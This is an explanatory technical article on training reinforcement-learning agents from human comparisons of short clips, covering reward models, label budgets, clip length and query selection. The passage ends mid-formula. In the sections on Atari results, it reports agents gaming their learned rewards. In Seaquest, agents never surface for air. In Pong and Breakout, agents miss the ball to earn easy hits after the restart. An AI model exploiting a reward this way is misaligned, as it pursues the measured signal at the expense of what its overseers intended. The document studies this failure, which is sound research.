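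Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for removing variable-length episodes, which was that the ending reveals part of the task. If rewards are positive and episodes end when the Hopper falls, it gets more reward by staying upright, even before anyone has compared any clips. The documentation for the imitation library makes the same point about CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the episode ends if it falls. An algorithm can solve this task by learning only that the reward is positive, so an impressive result on such a task might be weak evidence of how well the algorithm learns from people. By default, the library blocks the 2017 method on tasks with variable-length episodes.

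In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the early endings with a penalty in the true reward, and the agent had to learn about this penalty from comparisons. Atari games still restarted after they ended, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or the game was over. The researchers also covered the on-screen score, because a reward model could otherwise have learned to use it.

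### The networks

For the robots, the reward model is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The Hopper robot's 11 observations and three motor commands make 14 inputs, which gives the network about 5,200 adjustable weights. In Atari, the input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame would not show, for example, which way the ball in Pong is moving. The frames pass through four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns by sliding small filters across the image. Each layer has 16 filters. From the first layer to the last, the filters are 7, 5, 3 and 3 pixels wide and move 3, 2, 1 and 1 pixels at a time. A layer of 64 units then combines the results into one number.

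Both networks use leaky ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01. The Atari network also uses batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network in a steady range, and dropout, which switches off a random half of the units during training.

| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
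| Standard deviation of rewards | 1 | 0.05 |
| Policy training method | TRPO | A2C |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Labels from a random policy | 25% of the total | 500 |
| Relative labelling rate after $T$ frames | $\dfrac{2\text{ million}}{T + 2\text{ million}}$ | $\dfrac{5\text{ million}}{T + 5\text{ million}}$ |

### Learning from a few hundred labels

With 5,200 weights and only 900 answers about the backflip, the network could memorise the answers instead of learning what people like. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, normalised each one's output separately, and averaged the results. Each model trained on its own random sample of the answers, which was as large as the full set but drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times and others not at all. They also used disagreement among the three models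 to choose which clips to show next, with mixed results.

For each model, they held out $1/e$ of the labels (about 37%) to test its predictions on labels it had not trained on. They don't explain this choice, but a random sample drawn with replacement, as large as the full set, also leaves out about $1/e$ of the labels on average. For the backflip, this would be about 330 of the 900 labels.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the $\ell_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to keep the loss on these held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, for example, the held-out loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. A higher value suggests that the network is memorising its training labels and needs a stronger penalty, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong and the network could learn more from the data.

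### Training on a reward that keeps changing

The reward for a given action in a given state changes whenever the reward model changes, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it stays the same throughout training. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with changing rewards. These methods adjust the policy directly, and the versions used here learn from recent experience. Other methods store old experience and reuse it many times, and any rewards stored with it go out of date. Ibarz and colleagues used one such method, deep Q-learning, but stored the experience without rewards and had the reward model supply them when the experience was reused.

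For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which keeps each new policy close to the previous one. TRPO relies on these small steps to keep the agent exploring, but they may not be enough if the reward changes after the policy has settled on one way of moving. They therefore added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. The bonus was the only policy-training setting they had to tune. For the Atari games, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which estimates the value of each state to compute advantages.

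The timing of the labels also matters. If nearly all of them come at the start, the reward model learns to distinguish one kind of flailing from another but gives little guidance on a half-finished flip. If too few come at the start, the policy first trains on nearly meaningless rewards. Christiano and colleagues first collected a batch of labels on clips from a random policy, then requested new ones at a falling rate. For the robots, the rate fell to half its initial value after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million. In Atari, they also trained the reward model on the first batch for 200 passes before the agent started learning, because a policy that trains on a bad reward may never recover.

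As labels accumulate, new ones make up a smaller share of the total, even though they cover the agent's current behaviour. The Atari system therefore kept only the latest 3,000 labels and trained on them repeatedly. In a run with 5,500 labels, it had dropped the first 2,500 by the end. Ibarz and colleagues instead kept every label.

Several of these choices turned out to be optional, at least on easy tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because choosing clips by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random and slowed the reward model down. Rahtz used a single reward model, a constant labelling rate and dropout as the only protection against memorising. His agents still learned to play Pong from synthetic labels and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from labels he made himself. But he noted that his Enduro labels covered nearly every position a car could have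 on the track, so the reward model might have memorised them.

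## How well did the first deep-learning systems do?

For most of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. The agent learned only from comparisons, and the researchers used the hidden reward to measure how well it did. They couldn't do this for a backflip, which has no official score and can only be judged by watching. Some agents trained on labels from people, and others on synthetic labels from a program that chose the clip with the higher true reward. For reference, the researchers also trained agents directly on the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

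### Simulated robots

In five of the eight robot tasks, a hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a cheetah and an ant had to move to the right. Reacher had to keep its tip near a target, and the other two tasks were to keep a single and a double pendulum upright. Every true reward was an at most quadratic function of distances, positions and speeds. The researchers removed the usual penalty for large motor forces, because people can't see forces in a video.

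On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task, which took a contractor 35 to 60 minutes, nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less steady. Human labels were usually a little less useful than synthetic labels produced by a program, and in the worst case they were half as efficient.

These comparisons are rough. Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, while the others average five, so luck could explain a small gap on any one task. One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. On the other six tasks, the labels came from people who didn't know the algorithm. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor didn't keep to the labelling schedule.

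On Ant, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. The researchers told contractors to prefer an ant that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both ants were upright or neither was. This worked as reward shaping, since standing up is a useful first step towards walking. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Some of the credit belongs to the researchers, who chose the priority that the contractors applied.

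With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, which is odd because the program computed the labels from that same reward. Christiano and colleagues explained the result by saying that the reward model gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner. A conference reviewer found this unsatisfying and argued that the labels should do strictly worse. The explanation is possible, since a signal with less information can still be easier to learn from, but the researchers did not test it, and the two sets of agents also differed in other ways. In the published version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues added that the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus might be responsible.

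### Atari games

The seven Atari games were harder, and each run with human feedback used 5,500 labels. Contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, because it is hard to tell what a game is about from short clips.

Synthetic labels gave mixed results. On Beamrider and Pong, 3,300 of them were enough to match or come close to training on the real score. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agents got near that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but didn't reach that level. On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and they often matched the results of about 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels sometimes did worse because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and uneven working hours concentrated the labels on a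 few stages of the agent's progress.

Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Short clips of the game can be confusing to judge. In DeepMind's account of the work, Leike and colleagues wrote that the method "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout. That is harsher than the paper's results for Breakout, which were scores of 20 with synthetic labels and 50 with enough of them.

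In Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked better than synthetic labels based on the score. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the synthetic labels gave it little to learn from. Looking back a year later, Ibarz and colleagues listed its score with synthetic labels as 0. But people tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress towards passing a car. With their labels, the agent did better than the same kind of learning algorithm trained on the game's real score, and Leike and colleagues described the result as superhuman.

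The human labels seem to have made up for a weakness in that particular algorithm. Christiano and colleagues note that the result was comparable to that of deep Q-learning trained on the real score. When Ibarz and colleagues switched to deep Q-learning, synthetic labels alone were enough for a score of about 1,600. The switch did not help everywhere:

| Game | 2017 algorithm, 5,500 synthetic labels | Deep Q-learning, 6,800 synthetic labels |
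|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

On four of these games, the choice of algorithm changed the score by a factor of two or more, so a poor score does not necessarily mean the reward model was bad. More labels did not always help. Agents trained with deep Q-learning scored higher on Beamrider and Qbert with 3,400 labels than with 6,800.

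### Behaviours without a reward function

Christiano and colleagues then taught three behaviours for which they had no reward, using the same settings as before. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright. With 800 comparisons, the cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg in under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, after about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly even with them much of the time, but had trouble when the background changed.

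These demonstrations are the closest match to how someone would use the method in practice, but they are also the weakest evidence in the paper, because the researchers gave all the feedback themselves and the videos are the only measure of success. The benchmark tasks provide stronger evidence, since they have objective scores and mostly use outside labellers, but they are less like practical use because their goals were easy to write down.

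### How much people watched, and what it cost

Christiano and colleagues put the share of the agent's behaviour that people judged at less than 1% in the paper's abstract, but at about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's page for the paper. For Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps the agents trained for, which fits only the first figure. The lower figure may describe the robot tasks, where 700 comparisons covered only 21,000 to 84,000 steps.

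They also estimated the cost of an Atari run. A day on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about 25 dollars. Labelling 5,000 pairs took roughly five hours, or 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. Since computing already cost nearly as much as labelling, they argued that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

The estimate is optimistic about labour. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour, and at that rate 5,000 labels take 6.7 hours and cost about 48 dollars. Neither figure includes failed runs or the time spent recruiting and instructing people. Still, the total was small enough to support the paper's main claim, that learning from preferences could be scaled up to deep reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues described this scaling as their key contribution, and two of the three conference reviewers thought the method differed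 little from earlier work on learning from preferences.

### Comparisons against numerical scores

The loss function probably explains why reward models for the robots learned better from comparisons than from the clips' true totals. The version trained on totals minimised the squared error of its predictions, which is sensitive to large values. Suppose three clips have true totals of 1, 2 and 100. Predicting 90 for the third adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for the first two adds only 2. Training therefore concentrates on the third clip and may leave the other two in the wrong order. When the model is trained on comparisons instead, a comparison between the first two clips counts as much as any other.

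Clipping the Atari rewards mostly removed this problem, although the two approaches still gave clearly different scores on individual games.

This experiment provides limited evidence about human ratings. The program's scores were perfectly consistent, which a person's would not be. But a person scoring clips from 0 to 10 could never give a 100, so human scores would avoid the problem that probably hurt the program's scores on the robot tasks.

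### Starting from demonstrations

An agent that begins with random actions may never reach the parts of a game where a person's judgement would be useful. If both clips show a character wandering around the first room, the agent learns very little from the person's choice between them. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Ibarz and colleagues therefore had the agent imitate an expert first and then learn from comparisons. The expert was a professional game tester who had played three to nine episodes of each game.

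The learning algorithm came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which introduced a method called DQfD. Like other forms of deep Q-learning, it trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. To make the agent copy the expert, DQfD adds a loss on the recorded demonstrations:

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a)\big] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and $\ell(a)$ is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network assigns a value of 3.0 to jumping and 2.6 to the best alternative. The loss is (2.6 + 1) − 3.0 = 0.6, and it reaches zero only when jumping's value is at least 1 higher than that of any other action. The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory throughout training, so the loss continues to favour the expert's actions.

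Training went as follows:

1. The policy learned to copy the tester and then played by itself.
2. An annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trained on the answers.
3. The policy trained on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
4. The policy played for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. New labels arrived along the way, and the reward model trained after every round.

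When people did the labelling, they worked through a new batch about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. At that pace, a full run takes more than ten days.

In some experiments, a program added extra labels automatically. It paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better. This assumed that the expert always plays better than the beginner.

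Ibarz and colleagues tested agents on nine games. Six came from the 2017 paper, and they added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these require long exploration before the player scores. They tried budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, mostly synthetic, and ran each experiment three times. These are the average scores of the tester and of three kinds of agent. The two kinds that learned from preferences used the full budget of synthetic labels.

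| Game | Tester | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
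| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped greatly on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. On Hero, extra labels made no difference unless the agent also had demonstrations. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A single demonstrated episode was often enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations also took less human time than labels. At the game's normal speed, the tester's recordings last from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Qbert, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

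Demonstrations lowered the score on Enduro, where the tester was much worse than the agent could become. Gradually reducing the pressure to imitate the tester during training fixed this, but it lowered the scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed that guidance. Automatic labels had a similar weakness. They raised scores on the three exploration games but lowered them on Breakout, because the tester never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball around behind them.

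The agents beat the one tester at Pong and Enduro, which Ibarz and colleagues describe as superhuman performance, but that tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points. In six of the nine games, the agent in the fourth column scored well below the tester. The worst case was Seaquest, where the agents never learned to bring their submarine to the surface for air. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agents and replaced it with a small penalty, and the agents gained more from the extra time spent shooting than they lost from the penalty. Comparisons also convey the sizes of rewards poorly. A program gives the same label when it compares 10 points with 11 as when it compares 10 with 100, so the reward model did not learn how much more valuable it was to bring divers to the surface than to shoot enemies.

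Ibarz and colleagues point out that the last column is an unfair benchmark, because its agents saw the true reward at every step. The other agents had labels for less than 1% of their experience, but still scored higher on Pong and Private Eye.

### Did preferences beat imitation?

Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which their approach beat pure imitation. In the abstract they claim seven, and in the discussion they say that about 1,000 comparisons were enough for this. In the results section they claim a win in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and say that in six games the win held in every condition. The count of eight may apply to the larger label budgets and seven to the smallest, but they don't explain the difference.

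The imitation scores appear only in a plot, so the table allows only a partial check of whether the agents beat imitation. According to *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in every game, so any agent that beat the tester must also have beaten imitation. The agents beat the tester in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. They scored below the tester in the other six games, so we can't tell from the table whether they beat imitation there.

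Private Eye is an exception, at least without automatic labels. Most pairs of clips from this game contain no points, so the labels are mostly ties, and training on them made the agent perform much worse than imitation. Automatic labels prevented this, probably because they trained the reward model to favour the expert's route.

### When human labels did worse

People labelled clips only for agents that also had demonstrations, providing 6,800 or 3,400 labels. Agents trained with these labels did about as well as those trained with synthetic labels on most games, better on Beamrider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

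The later system no longer failed at Qbert. Within a short clip, the reward model trained on human labels could not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two, but its total predicted reward over 1,000 steps still tracked the real score closely. So hard-to-judge clips can't fully explain the 2017 failure, although the algorithm and the number of labels had also changed.

The annotators gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, which explains part of the gap on the other games. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance hardly fell on most games, but it did fall on Montezuma's Revenge.

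The annotators were also trying to teach something different from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which do not lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. When the annotators favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, it often got stuck repeating the same fruitless movements.

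The same kind of shaping had helped on Ant and Enduro. The difference may be whether the agent can keep collecting the intermediate reward without moving on to the goal. Between two upright ants, the contractors preferred the faster one, so standing still was never an ant's best option. A Pong agent rewarded for hitting the ball has no similar reason to win the point.

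## Why compare short clips, and how long should they be?

A still picture of Hopper upside down in the air could come from a good backflip or a bad fall. A second or two of video usually shows which. A whole trajectory does too, but it takes much longer to watch and still yields only one judgement. That judgement is also harder to learn from. Training gives equal credit to every step of the preferred clip, so a longer clip spreads one judgement over more steps, including the bad ones.

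Very short clips may contain nothing to judge. Under the 2017 instructions for Atari, contractors were supposed to treat clips that began after the agent had died as average play. A program that compares scores has a similar problem, because it must call a tie whenever neither clip contains points. Christiano and colleagues found that ties were common in games where points are rare, but using clips instead of single states kept ties from becoming a large majority of the labels.

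### What the 2017 experiments found

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a query. That is little more than the combined length of the two clips, which each lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether clips were necessary by cutting them to a single step on the robot tasks. Performance changed a lot, and they concluded that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. They did not try this on Atari, where the reward model needs several frames as input.

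Clips probably did better than single steps in this experiment because comparing two 60-step clips gives information about 120 steps instead of two. The result doesn't show that people need context, because the labels were synthetic and a program that knows the true reward can judge a single step perfectly. The evidence that people need context is less formal. The researchers noticed that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare, so single frames would probably do even worse with human judges.

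When people made the comparisons, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. People took a while just to work out what was going on in short clips, but with longer clips, the time they needed grew roughly in line with clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest length at which time began to grow this way.

An example with invented numbers shows why this rule makes sense. Suppose a pair takes 3 seconds to judge if the clips last 1.5 seconds or less, and 6 seconds if they last 3 seconds. Lengthening the clips from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds makes each answer more useful without taking any more time. Lengthening them again to 3 seconds doubles the time per answer but makes each answer less than twice as useful, so an hour of judging is less useful overall. The right length depends on how quickly people can understand the task.

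Knox and colleagues later used synthetic labels to test clips of 1 to 20 steps. Longer clips helped a lot in one experiment, less in two others, and not at all in a fourth. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) suggests that no single length may be best. People could adjust the length to suit themselves during training, or the agent could adjust it based on how detailed the feedback needs to be.

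### Clips against whole trajectories

Akrour and colleagues had used whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as those earlier experiments in less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. The estimate is necessarily rough because a program made all the comparisons in *APRIL*.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect less from long clips. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied an agent whose episodes of $H$ steps are cut into $m$ equal clips. A judge gives each clip a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the clip's total reward. If no step's reward is larger than $r_{\max}$, the reward that the agent loses while learning grows with

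$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

The quantity $H r_{\max}/m$ is the largest total reward a clip can have. If it is 10, the factor is about 148. Halving the clip length lowers the factor to about 12. Du and colleagues proved that any algorithm must incur nearly this much loss in the worst case. But if the judge reports each clip's total reward as a number, cutting the episode into more clips hardly helps.

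The difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Du and colleagues analysed ratings of single clips, but comparisons use the same curve. Suppose one clip is better than another by 0.2 per step. Over 10 steps it leads by 2, and a judge prefers it 88% of the time. If one of its steps were better by another 0.5, the probability would rise to 92%, a change we could detect with enough answers. Over 100 steps the lead is 20, and the same improvement changes the probability by less than a billionth. The judge's answer is then almost certain, so it gives almost no information about any single step.

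This argument assumes that people become surer as clips get longer, which they may not. Someone who compares the average quality of two clips would be no more certain after 100 steps than after 10. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) simulated judges of whole trajectories this way, scaling the difference in total reward so that a given difference in average reward always produced the same preference probability. Without data from people, we can treat the exponential penalty as a warning about long clips, but not as a measure of how much harm they do.

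*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the analysis to problems where the reward is a weighted sum of features. It also lets the learning algorithm choose how many clips to use and where to cut them, and finds that both choices can affect learning. For example, a cut in the middle of Hopper's flip would separate the take-off from the landing.

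### A formula for the trade-off

Assmus and colleagues observe that no theory had explained the benefit of clips over whole trajectories in learning from preferences. Their method trains a policy directly on comparisons of clips, without a reward model. In their theory, the judge considers the rewards inside a clip and guesses how well the current policy would do from the clip's last step onwards. The 2017 contractors, by contrast, were told not to look beyond the clip.

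Suppose the judge's guess about the future is wrong by at most $\nu$, and the judge watches $N$ steps in total, divided into clips of $L$ steps. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in the estimated value of the policy is then at most

$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} \;+\; \frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The square root comes from sampling, because longer clips mean fewer clips to average over in the same $N$ steps. The term with $\nu$ comes from the judge's guess and shrinks as clips get longer, because the judge sees more of the outcome and discounting reduces the weight of what follows.

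To see how the two errors compete, take rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and a $\delta$ of 0.05. No policy can then earn a return above 100. If the judge's guess can be wrong by up to 30, the formula gives these limits:

| Clip length | Error from the guess | Total error, 9,000 steps watched | Total error, 90,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 30.6 |
| 50 | 18.3 | 32.6 | 22.9 |
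| 100 | 11.1 | 31.3 | 17.5 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 36.6 | 12.6 |

Of these four lengths, 100 steps is best for the smaller budget and 300 for the larger one. When a judge can watch more footage, the clips can be longer because there will still be enough of them.

Assmus and colleagues tested this prediction on the simulated cheetah, using clips of 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. The best length rose with the budget, as predicted. They averaged the results over 4,000 runs, which suggests that the differences were small compared with the random variation between runs. The best lengths were much shorter than those in the table, so the formula can predict the direction of the effect but can't be used to calculate a clip length.

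A program, rather than people, compared the clips in this test. It drew 50 answers for each pair and used the reward the agent went on to collect in that run as its guess about the future. The formula also measures effort only in steps watched. Christiano and colleagues found that people need time to understand a clip before they can judge it, and including this fixed time would make the best clip length longer than the formula gives.

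### What a sum of step rewards cannot express

A longer clip gives the judge more context, but the standard reward model cannot use that context. It scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so rearranging the steps of a clip would not change the total. A person may care a lot about the order. A Hopper that stumbles and then recovers looks better than one that hops well and then stumbles, even if the two clips contain equally good and bad moments.

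A sum of rewards can account for some decisive moments. The Atari instructions said that a clip showing the agent's death was "definitely bad", and a reward model can learn this by giving death a large negative reward. A sum is less suitable when a moment's importance depends on the rest of the clip. Suppose a judge only cares whether Hopper completes a flip, and considers two flips no better than one. If each flip adds $x$ to the score, then $2x$ must equal $x$, so $x$ is zero. But then a clip with a flip scores no higher than one without, which contradicts the judge's preference.

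The usual remedy is to let the reward depend on earlier steps. The Atari reward model did this slightly, since its input was the last four frames. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention that a reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, and suggest a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next.

### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed two parts of the standard model. The reward at each step depends on all the steps of the clip so far, and each step has a weight that depends on the whole clip. The score of a clip is

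$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

and the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as before. The weights in a clip add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average.

This solves the problem of the two flips. Suppose a completed flip has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. In a clip with one flip, the model can put all the weight on that moment, so the clip scores 1. In a clip with two flips, it can give each a weight of 0.5, so the clip still scores 1. A clip without a flip scores 0.

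The network is a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. One layer reads the observations and actions in order and summarises what has happened up to each step. A second layer computes a reward from each summary, then compares the summaries with one another to set each reward's weight. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as the 2017 method.

The weights help the model explain people's choices, but they play no part in training the agent. At each step, the network reads the last 100 steps and outputs a reward, and the agent maximises the ordinary discounted sum of these rewards. A decisive moment therefore influences the agent more than other moments only if its reward is larger. The length of the clips also limits the model's memory. Kim and colleagues used clips of 100 steps, or 3 seconds, twice as long as the 2017 robot clips.

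They tested the model on fixed sets of recorded behaviour, with 100 to 1,000 labels per task. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The locomotion tasks used Hopper and a two-legged walker, and in the manipulation tasks a robot arm lifted a cube or moved a can. The researchers gave the labels themselves. These are the average results over eight runs, as success rates for manipulation and otherwise as scores on a scale where 100 is expert performance:

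| Tasks | True reward | Standard reward model | Recurrent network, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Manipulation | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The large gain on AntMaze is the most convincing result. Most of the gain in locomotion comes from one of the two Hopper datasets, where the score rose from 11.6 to 84.5, and there was little difference on the walker. The recurrent network's rewards also depended on history, yet it did much worse in the maze. This could be because of the weights or because the two networks have different architectures.

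Synthetic labels, which a program produces by adding up rewards, help to show where the transformer's gains come from. In locomotion, the standard model scored 79.6 with synthetic labels and the transformer 80.1, so the transformer's advantage appeared only when people gave the labels. That would be expected if people do not judge clips by adding up rewards. In AntMaze, however, the transformer scored 50.0 with synthetic labels and the standard model 26.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history gives the agent a more helpful reward to learn from. If so, much of the gain in AntMaze does not depend on how people judge clips.

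In two example clips from the maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The judges' instructions were to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal. The weights therefore reflected a rule that the researchers had applied as judges, which is encouraging, but other people might not judge by such a clear rule.

Kim and colleagues also returned to the backflip, this time collecting labels during training. With 300 human labels, Hopper learned to do two backflips in a single jump, which they argue requires a reward that tracks the number of rotations. They report on their project page that an agent with the standard reward model and the same number of labels struggled to land. The evidence is a video rather than a score, as it was for the original backflip.

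A policy usually receives only the current state, so if the reward depends on history, two situations that look identical to the agent may earn different rewards. To address this, Kim and colleagues gave the agent the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input, but its average AntMaze score fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suspect this was because the training algorithm's designers had tuned its settings for agents without that input.

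Researchers have since built on the idea, but the simple sum is still used. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2024 successor by Verma and Metcalf that takes its weights from a network trained to predict what happens next in the environment. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to balance the preferences of several judges, still scores each clip by adding up its step rewards with equal weight.

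## How can the number of human labels be reduced?

Teaching Hopper the backflip took about 900 labels, which one person gave in under an hour. Other tasks need far more. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) allowed up to 50,000 labels for a simulated robot arm to learn a single task, such as opening a drawer. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, a person would need about 67 hours to give them all, so a program gave them instead. Researchers who want people to do the judging have to learn more from each label or get some labels from another source.

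### Which pairs should people compare?

An answer teaches the reward model little if the model already predicted it. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for pairs on which the three models in their ensemble disagreed. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs with the most varied predictions. This table gives invented predictions for three pairs of Hopper clips, as the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

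| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full flip and a fall | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| A half-turn and a high jump | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two nearly identical hops | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

All three models predict that a person will prefer the flip to the fall, so asking about that pair would probably waste time. Their predictions differ for the half-turn and the high jump, so any answer will show that at least one model was wrong. Christiano and colleagues' rule would pick this second pair.

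The rule has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice on Atari. Ideally, a program would ask the question whose answer should improve the agent most. But to calculate this exactly, it would have to work out how the agent would behave after training on each possible answer, which takes far too much computation.

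Lee and colleagues also tried a rule that picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to a coin toss. For a predicted probability $p$, they measured this with the entropy,

$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p$ is 0.5. Using the average prediction for $p$, the flip and the fall have an entropy of 0.23, while the other two pairs both have 0.69. On this measure, the two nearly identical hops look as useful as the pair that the models disagree about, although a person would probably just call them a tie.

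On a simulated four-legged robot, choosing pairs of clips by entropy or by disagreement worked better than choosing at random. Neither rule helped on a walker or a cheetah, which are easier to control. On the robot arm, the rules made little difference on the simple tasks but generally helped on the others. A program gave all the answers in these tests, and it could tell which of two very similar clips was better. People probably make more mistakes on such pairs, so the rules might help less when people give the labels.

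Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a promising question may also fail to help if it is about behaviour the agent no longer shows. Suppose Hopper can already jump and make a half-turn, but its stored experience still contains thousands of clips in which it lies on the ground. The reward models may disagree about which way of lying down is better. An answer would make them more accurate overall but teach Hopper nothing about finishing the flip. Hu and colleagues drew the pairs from the agent's most recent behaviour and gave recent experience more weight in training the policy. With these changes, agents learned more from the same number of labels.

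### Exploring first and reusing experience

At the start of training, no rule for choosing pairs can help much, because every clip shows random flailing. PEBBLE tackles this by letting the agent explore before anyone judges it. The agent also uses each step of its experience many times. Training goes as follows:

1. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent gets no feedback and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
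2. A judge compares a batch of clip pairs, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far.
3. The program uses the new reward model to recompute the reward for every step in the agent's stored experience.
4. The agent trains on this stored experience while it collects more. After a set number of steps, the process returns to the second stage.

The bonus for being in state $s$ is

$$\log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert,$$

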